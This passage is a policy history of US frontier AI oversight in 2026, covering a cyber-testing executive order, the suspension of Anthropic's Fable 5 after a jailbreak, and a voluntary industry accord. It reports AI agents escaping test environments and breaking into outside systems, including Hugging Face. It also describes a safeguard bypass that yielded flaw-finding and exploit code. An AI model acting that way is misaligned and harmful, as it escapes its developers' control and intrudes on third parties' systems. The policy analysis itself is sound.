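Trump signed the order privately on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes from the draft. The period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the Commerce secretary joined the list of officials to consult. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vance, thought that Sacks had perhaps succeeded in delaying the order but lost the larger dispute, since Trump had signed practically the same document.

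Most of the order deals with the government's own computer systems, cybercrime, and a new Treasury-led clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Section 3 is the part about AI developers (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

The section opens by giving three officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up the system: the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the homeland security secretary acting through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. They must consult NIST, but the order does not name the US center.

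Clause (a) requires the officials to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read strictly, that phrase refers to the threshold, but most lawyers think it also covers the decision about each model. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate."

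**Clause (b): the voluntary framework.** The officials must design, together with AI developers, a framework through which developers "would be able to" do three things:

- ask the government to determine whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for at most 30 days before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners," with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property;
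- work with the government to select the trusted partners who will get early access.

The order does not define "trusted partner." Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS presumed that the term could include allied governments, but noted that Canada, Australia and New Zealand had received access to Mythos only that week.

Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This rules out using the order to create Hassett's FDA-style system for AI. The May draft contained the same sentence, so it had not been enough to reassure Sacks.

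Under clause (b), the 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners. Public release comes later, if at all, and the order does not limit how long a model may stay with the partners, as Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer five. Many accounts wrongly describe the 30 days as ending at public release. Fortune (2026) reported that the government could vet models for up to a month "before their public release." The same error appears in the introductions to CNAS's notes on the order and to *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, a collection of expert comments from the Atlantic Council by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues.

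### One model's path through the process

Suppose a company's own testers find its new model unusually good at hacking. The company plans to release the model to a group of banks and utilities on October 1 and to the public on December 1. The order would apply in the following steps, and the company could decline any of the first five.

1. In August the company asks the government whether the model is a covered frontier model. **It may decline** by never asking. The order gives agencies no power to demand the model or the company's test results.

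2. The agencies run the classified benchmark and the NSA director finds the model above the threshold. **The company may decline** to hand over enough access for a thorough test, because the 30-day provision applies only to models that already have the designation. If it disputes the result, the order offers no appeal, though the company hardly needs one when the designation puts it under no obligation.

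3. From September 1 officials examine the model for 30 days. **The company may decline** altogether, allow a shorter period, or hold out for stricter confidentiality terms.

4. The officials discover that the model can break into the control system of a power plant. They can warn the company, and the clearinghouse can help arrange patches. **The company may decline** to add safeguards or postpone its launch, since the order requires neither.

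5. The company and the government choose the banks and utilities together. **The company may decline** and pick its own partners, as Anthropic originally did, or skip the partner stage and go straight to the public. If it skips the stage, the 30 days have no date to run to.

6. On December 1 the company releases the model to the public. It needs no permission, and the order contains no further review.

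If the 30 days ended at public release, officials would first see this model on November 1, a month after the banks and utilities. The government would lose the head start that the order is mainly meant to provide.

A company that keeps the model for its own research never has to enter the process. James Sanders of CNAS warned that this might lead developers to use more of their models internally. Internal use of a powerful hacking model is not obviously safer, as the escapes from test environments that summer showed.

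Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order does not specify any consequences for declining, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. Caleb Withers of CNAS expected developers to keep the government's "carrots and sticks" in mind, especially with Anthropic still listed as a supply-chain risk. Within weeks, Anthropic had another reason to do so, when the administration required it to suspend access to a model (covered in the next section).

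### Comparison with Biden's order

| | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; evading human control | Cyber capabilities |
| Duty on developers | Report training activities, security measures and test results | None; developers may offer access |
| Who measures the model | The developer, with guidance from NIST | The government |
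| Secrecy | Computing threshold printed in the order | Classified benchmark; results shared "as appropriate" |
| Lead agency | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA director makes the key decision |

The largest change is in what developers are required to do, and some coverage missed it. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described Biden's approach as voluntary too. But Biden's order required developers to submit their safety results, as Axios clarified in a correction to its own story.

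The order's narrower focus on hacking is nearly as serious a problem for the moderates. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. The US center could still test it under the May agreements, if its developer had signed one.

Trump's order improves on Biden's in one respect, because its threshold depends on models' measured ability instead of computing power. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls the benchmark a sturdier basis for reviewing models, and argues that a workable mandatory system would need one like it.

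The drawback of that improvement is secrecy. Sanders found it unusual for the whole process to be classified, because evaluators often keep their questions secret but routinely publish methods and results, even for cyber tests. If officials raise the threshold so that fewer models qualify, the public may never know. The law firm Ropes & Gray added that developers may not be able to tell in advance whether a model is covered, and that foreign companies may hesitate to give their models to an American signals intelligence agency.

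Daniel Remler of CNAS called it a "mystery" that the US center was not at least a co-leader. One likely reason is that, as Kahn noted, its experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the NSA's expertise in hacking. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House adviser, feared that splitting cyber tests from the center's other work would leave companies unsure which agency to deal with.

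### How lawyers and critics read the order

The Congressional Research Service saw the order mostly as a continuation of earlier policies built on voluntary testing and of a broader shift from AI safety to AI security. It also said that dangerous models could go undetected if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short. Federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could also attract hackers.

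Whether officials have enough time to test depends on how much of the 30 days companies allow. Thirty days contain about 21 business days, slightly more than the European code's minimum of 20 for most tests. A company that allowed only a week would give officials far less.

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* doubted that the order would change much in practice, since five major developers already had agreements with the US center. In *Oversight by Invitation*, the lawyers Loring, Lee and colleagues (2026) argued that the developers most likely to volunteer already test their models, so the review adds least where companies cooperate and does not reach those that care most about speed. They also argued that the system lacks the power to say no, which normally separates oversight from observation.

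Just Security's critic had the opposite fear, that the order could give officials and a few companies too much power. They could restrict a model indefinitely to "trusted partners" they had picked, under rules they had written together. Large developers might welcome this because it would let them borrow the government's authority and keep competitors out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the order, and Anthropic called it "an important step." On the day Trump signed it, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations, after weeks of work with partners that included the US government.

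The same critic argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without a statute, so the word "voluntary" may reflect the limits of his powers as well as his preferences. Those limits explain the lack of a licensing system better than the lack of a reporting duty, since Biden had imposed a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act.

In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations described the order as an attempt to give defenders time to fix software flaws before attackers get similar tools. He expected the leading American labs to participate, if only to avoid stricter rules, but thought defenders' advantage might be short because researchers had already reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about flaws with open models. He added that finding flaws is often the easy part, and that school districts and water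 plants struggle to install the patches they already have.

Nguyen was more concerned with the benchmark. A model that performs unremarkably in an isolated test may become a strong hacking tool once someone connects it to other software. A narrow definition of "covered" would therefore miss dangerous models, while a broad one would overload the few people able to run the tests.

The agencies already had few people to do this work. CISA's staff had fallen from 3,400 to 2,200, and the US center had 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?*. The center had employed about 30 people in early 2025, before it took on three more companies. The order provided no new money, and the agencies had until August 1 to build the benchmark, set the threshold and agree on a framework with the developers.

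## June to August 2026: withheld results and a suspended model

Trump's June 2 order required the agencies to complete a classified test and a framework. Before they had finished, other officials told the US center to stop publishing its assessments, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models.

### The halt to publication

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The Journal expected the center to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

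The officials worried that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a good reason to withhold some details but a weak reason to stop every report, because the center's three full evaluations since its 2025 renaming had all covered Chinese models whose weights anyone could download.

There also seems to have been a turf dispute. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing, and the Journal considered the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A week earlier, OpenAI had called for a stronger center.

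Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on June 26 in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He supported the order's aims and praised the National Security Agency's expertise, but he wanted the agency and the center to work together. He argued that open findings help outside researchers and that the center's reports on DeepSeek help American businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the two officials to let the center publish "to the extent possible."

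The pause was either partial or short, because the center published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July. The center had published no full report on an American model since 2024, so the public lost less information through the pause than it would seem from the headlines.

### The June 12 letter

On the day the Journal's story appeared, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without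 finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. This applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

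Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately notify a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he cited two legal provisions. One covers exports that serve military intelligence in specified countries, including China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

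According to the essay, neither provision seems to fit. Lutnick applied a rule about a few countries to citizens of every country, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It is also unclear whether letting someone use a chatbot counts as an export. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the company releases the technology itself. Fable's users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

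Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival could distill the model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the export rules exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it, so in the past the possibility of extraction has not been enough to establish a deemed export. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

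### The evidence behind the letter

Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on the information, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

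On June 12 the government gave Anthropic only a verbal account of this evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company later repeated the work with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight other models that Anthropic tried on the exploit could write it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small models.

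Anthropic had a stake in that result, but it had some outside support. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that at least one security researcher who saw the Amazon work described it as defensive research and disputed that it was a jailbreak. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind a set of filters, and the government's best argument is that a person who gets past the filters once might find a way to the more dangerous abilities. That argument does not depend on how serious these particular flaws were.

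There may have been another motive. Hoefer mentions a report, based on a single source, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic denied that officials had ever raised this with the company. But Lutnick did express fear in his letter that Chinese and Russian intelligence services would use the models, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). That fear would explain the restriction by nationality better than the jailbreak does, because an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. However, Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak, which suggests that the jailbreak mattered a good deal.

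Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said the US center was responsible for those assessments. S&P Global's account of the hearing mentions no particular test or score.

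Anthropic's account makes it harder to believe that the center's findings justified the letter. The company says the center's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." This is the company's summary of the center's opinion, so it deserves some caution.

### How access returned

During two weeks of talks, Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable. The filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

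On June 26 Lutnick allowed government-approved organizations to resume using Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. He wrote that safeguards were now sufficient to give access to "certain trusted partners," a term that Trump's order also uses. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company promised officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for government tests. Some of this continued existing work, but the company made the pledges while it was trying to get its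 best products back on sale.

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. Officials asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### Export control in place of an evaluation rule

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order stating that its section on AI developers authorized no mandatory licensing. That limit applied only to the section itself, so Lutnick could still require a license under export law. The agencies had not yet built the classified test, and the order gave Commerce only a consultative role in building it, as the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity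 Policy* (2026) pointed out.

The American testing program had never included a federal power to stop a release. Lutnick's letter showed that the government could find such a power, but he used it in almost the opposite way from what the moderates had proposed. In Karnofsky's if-then commitments, everyone knows beforehand which test result will trigger which safeguard. Anthropic could not have known which finding would lead to a suspension, and it negotiated the remedy afterward. Hoefer, a government relations strategist, observed that the center could already assess models, but that the government lacked a published standard setting out "which findings trigger which restrictions."

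Hoefer describes two ways to write such a standard. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available tools do not. Under a capability-based approach, they restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if other tools have it too. If Anthropic's retests are right, the incremental approach would not have restricted Fable. The capability-based approach could have justified the letter, but it would also have applied to GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale. Hoefer thinks the capability-based approach is harder to dismiss than its critics admit, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. He also warns that agencies may favor it because it is easier to administer, whether or not it is the right choice.

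After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many different attack tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could discover it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two questions. It might score higher on the others, since Anthropic also described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The companies would still need to decide how to combine the four scores, and the government which total justifies a suspension.

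Export controls are also a poor substitute for a safety rule because they regulate who uses a model and where. Lutnick's letter left American citizens free to use Fable, and it led to a general recall only because Anthropic could not identify them. Export controls would do little about a model whose weights are already public. Reddie notes that such models have avoided export restrictions because no one can practically contain them after publication.

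The episode still put pressure on companies to follow the voluntary process in Trump's order. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not. His warning supplied some of the consequences for noncompliance that the order lacked, but only as a threat. He also said that "is informed" letters, unlike license applications, do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

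Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler expected more rules on model releases, though he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security." Anthropic wanted a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

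### The center's changing leadership

The center, which Kessler credited with the government's risk assessments, had unstable leadership during these months. The White House pushed out Collin Burns on April 23, his fourth day as director, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). MeriTalk, also citing the Post, reported that the White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. A Commerce official told the Daily Signal only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

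His replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned after three months, and Commerce confirmed his departure on July 20. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the departure abrupt, but *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official said his appointment had been interim from the outset. If so, a temporary director led the center through the new company agreements, the publishing pause and the Fable dispute.

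NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as the center's acting head while he looked for a permanent one. By November the center's staff were also reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their August 1 deadline. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official account added little to what was in the order. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests are voluntary and measure, before a model is released, how well it can carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is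 done*.

White House staff discussed the framework with industry on August 4. The administration planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It still had not released the text by September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

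The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sued four agencies on September 1. The first result was 132 pages from the White House science office, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026) published them on September 15 in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found, which total 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), they include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31. The framework was therefore still secret in early November.

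The government cited three FOIA exemptions to withhold the seven-page document. One protects classified information, although Constantin had reported in August that only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, not the framework itself. Either part of the text is classified after all or officials have changed their position. Another exemption protects internal government deliberations, which is an awkward basis for withholding a finished policy that officials have discussed with companies.

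### The arguments over secrecy

There are good reasons to keep a cyber test secret. Foreign intelligence services could learn from it which attacks American models can carry out, and developers could train their models on the questions. A published threshold would let a developer aim just below it. Companies may also share more about unreleased models if they trust officials to keep the arrangements confidential.

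These reasons apply mainly to the questions, the threshold and any unpatched flaws, but critics were asking for other information. More than two dozen organizations on the left and right signed a letter, reported by Semafor in September, asking the White House to share "the parameters of the process." Protect Democracy made a narrower request for the framework's text, the identity of the "trusted partners," the legal authority, and the terms for joining the clearinghouse that handles software flaws. A government could release all of that without revealing a test question. Scores can sometimes be published too, as the UK institute had done with Mythos Preview's hacking results that spring.

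The secrecy also affects competition, because small developers cannot prepare for a review whose terms they have never seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy favors the large companies that have read the rules, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

Michelle De Mooy, whose article Protect Democracy submitted to the court, feared that a process based on White House discretion would "harden into the permanent structure of frontier AI governance" without public input. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, told Marcus that secret criteria invite corruption and also mistakes that more openness could prevent. In August, her group had asked for fast treatment because new models were already going through the review and the records' value was "measured in weeks," according to Protect Democracy's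 *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). Twelve weeks after the request, the government refused to release the framework.

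## September to December 2026: the voluntary accord and the renamed US center

Officials could keep the testing framework secret, but in the same months AI companies disclosed that some of their own tests had gone badly wrong, with AI agents leaving their test environments and getting into other organizations' computer systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. By late September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered outside systems without authorization, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta disclosed its own testing incident in early August, at about the time the UK institute published its report on agents that had attacked strangers.

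Much of the testing program concerned how criminals might use a model after its release. In these incidents, the models themselves caused the damage while their developers were testing them, so a check just before release would have come too late.

The disclosures soon became a political problem. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* traces that autumn's push for safety measures to the Hugging Face breach. Some company leaders, most prominently Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were also asking for slower development. Plaintiffs in a San Francisco class action accused OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law and cited the state's SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy was no defense. During a visit by Xi Jinping in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

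In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports these figures and the local opposition to data centers that worried Republicans before the November midterms. The poll does not show how much of the concern came from the incidents.

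### The accord of September 29

Trump invited the companies' leaders to lunch at the White House on September 29. That morning he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, and by evening he had posted a one-page agreement with a page of signatures. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," but the White House called it an accord on "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI. He ordered federal agencies to adopt that name the same day.

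Six company leaders signed alongside Trump: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, did not sign. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives nearly the whole text, which asks each company to set up four "layers of controls and audits":

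1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
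3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
4. An independent board committee that oversees the other three layers, receives their reports, and makes sure the company fixes any problems they reveal.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the accord, over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," but the companies promised to follow the steps whether or not a law requires them.

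### What the auditor and the directors would do

The outside auditor checks only whether a company's controls do what the company intends them to do. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Suppose a company's new model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Under the accord, the company's monitoring should detect this ability, the internal team and the auditor should each confirm that the monitoring worked, and the directors should then receive a report. The company could still release the model and comply with the accord, because the accord doesn't define the problems that a company must fix. Under the kind of if-then commitment Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2024, the company would have promised in advance to withhold the model until its safeguards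 were strong enough.

The accord deals better with the summer's incidents. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer during a test has clearly escaped its developer's control, so the directors would have to make sure the company fixed the fault.

The board committee might also have helped with a failure reported on the day of the signing. The New York Times found that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Under the accord, the teams running the controls report to independent directors as well as to executives. The committee would still depend on what staff chose to tell it, and the accord gives it no explicit power to stop a release.

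The European code of practice is stricter about outside scrutiny, since it sets conditions for the testers' independence and gives the Commission's AI Office the results. The White House accord does not define "independent," require the company to publish the auditor's findings, or give the government a right to see them.

### Comparison with the commitments of 2023 and 2024

President Biden had also collected voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, told his White House that they would have their models tested before release, partly by independent experts. The Seoul commitments followed ten months later.

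| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies at signing | Seven | Sixteen | Six |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent experts help test models before release | Companies consider outside evaluations as appropriate | An auditor checks that controls work |
| Limit on dangerous models | None | No development or deployment if the company cannot keep risk below its own threshold | None |
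| Public information | Reports on models' abilities and limits | A published safety framework | None required |
| Role for the board | Not specified | Not specified | An independent committee |

The board committee is the clearest addition. The promise that a company's own models will not hack outside systems is also new in such explicit form, and is a direct response to the summer's incidents. The emphasis on auditing controls is another change. Testers in 2024 mostly examined what a model could do, whereas auditors under the accord examine whether the company would notice and respond if the model did something it shouldn't. Auditing controls may matter more as models become more capable, because a test showing that a model can hack is no longer surprising.

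The accord sets no threshold, includes no promise to hold a model back, and does not require testing before release. These were the parts of the earlier commitments that came closest to the moderates' program. The accord does not cancel the Seoul promises, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had all made, but the text that news outlets reproduced does not mention them.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the companies were already doing or had already promised some of the four steps. The accord probably changes least at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already worked with outside evaluators. It may change more at Meta, which had no announced testing agreement with the US center that spring.

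### Monitoring and enforcement

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but announced no penalty for breaking it. He expected the companies to police each other because, he said, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

The companies' reasons to avoid a public disaster existed before the summer's incidents and did not prevent them. Because the companies compete, each has an interest in exposing its rivals' failures, but also in keeping standards low enough to meet easily. The accord gives them no right to inspect each other's work.

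Trump also said about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise," and he would soon name an official to oversee the agreement. Asked about misuse of AI, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could catch offenders. Duball noted that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

State law could make some of the promises enforceable. Under SB 53, California could penalize a large developer that wrote the four layers into its published safety framework and then ignored them. The accord does not ask companies to put the layers in their frameworks.

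Amodei, who signed the accord, called it "a start" and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion." Zuckerberg, another signer, said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI who had opposed the draft testing order in May, was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The libertarian Cato Institute was also fairly positive. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) saw a path toward a standard for self-regulation and called the document "in many ways a positive step." He thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered, though. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety.

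Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the country should put "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the competitive race that he blamed for unsafe decisions. Critics have another reason for doubt, since Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump.

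Congress was unlikely to act soon on the accord's suggestion of a law. Speaker Mike Johnson, who joined Trump at the meeting, told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's 2024 AI task force, which had backed work on AI evaluation. He also said consensus was "elusive." Duball described the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposed.

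### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force." Trump said it would coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. This is a much wider group than the companies that had seen the secret testing framework.

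The members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, describes Clayton and Ferguson as its joint heads, which would give the trade commission more weight than Trump's September remarks suggested.

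None of these six people comes from the Commerce Department, which runs the US center. Clayton's appointment moves AI policy closer to the intelligence agencies. One of them, the National Security Agency, already had the main authority to decide which models count as covered under Trump's June order.

The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the period began with Trump's announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027. It could recommend thresholds, mandatory tests or a legal basis for the US center, but Trump did not mention any of these when he described the job.

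The Force may be the committee Trump had promised would oversee the accord, although his announcement did not connect the two. In early November the White House emphasized that Trump had formally established the Force and commissioned a separate report on AI risks from his council of science advisers. It did not mention any test, standard or rule that the Force had produced. The administration had also not explained how it would check whether companies kept their promises.

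### The US center in November

The US center received its third name that autumn, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed Trump's order on what the government should call AI, and there is no sign that it came with new duties.

In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News on November 8, the Associated Press reported that the center still had only an acting director and had stopped publishing its research. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and the British government had promised its institute more money two weeks earlier.

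The center's reports seem to have stopped after its July assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. In August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

Two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked at the center. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center.

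Critics fear that political officials could change or tone down findings, including those on cyberattacks and biological weapons, to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy. The Associated Press did not report any case of interference. But outsiders would have trouble detecting it, because the center no longer publishes results that they could compare with a company's claims or another laboratory's tests. An informal arrangement is also harder for Congress to examine than a written one.

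Supporters of the arrangement argue that access to the president's circle could give the center more prominence and perhaps more funding. The center needed both. Trump's June order had given other agencies the main roles in testing, and the center had lost two directors since April. A patron in the White House might have protected it from some of these losses.

By November 8, however, the center still had no permanent director and no announced budget increase. The new reporting line reduced the center's independence, but it was never very independent. It has no founding statute, and White House officials had already removed one director and told it to pause its reports before then.

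## Company testing commitments, 2025 to 2026

No American official had standing power to stop a release because of a bad test result, so what happened after one depended mostly on the companies' own safety frameworks. During 2025 and 2026 the leading developers rewrote those frameworks and generally gave themselves more discretion. They also held several models back, though seldom because a published threshold required it.

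### The Paris deadline

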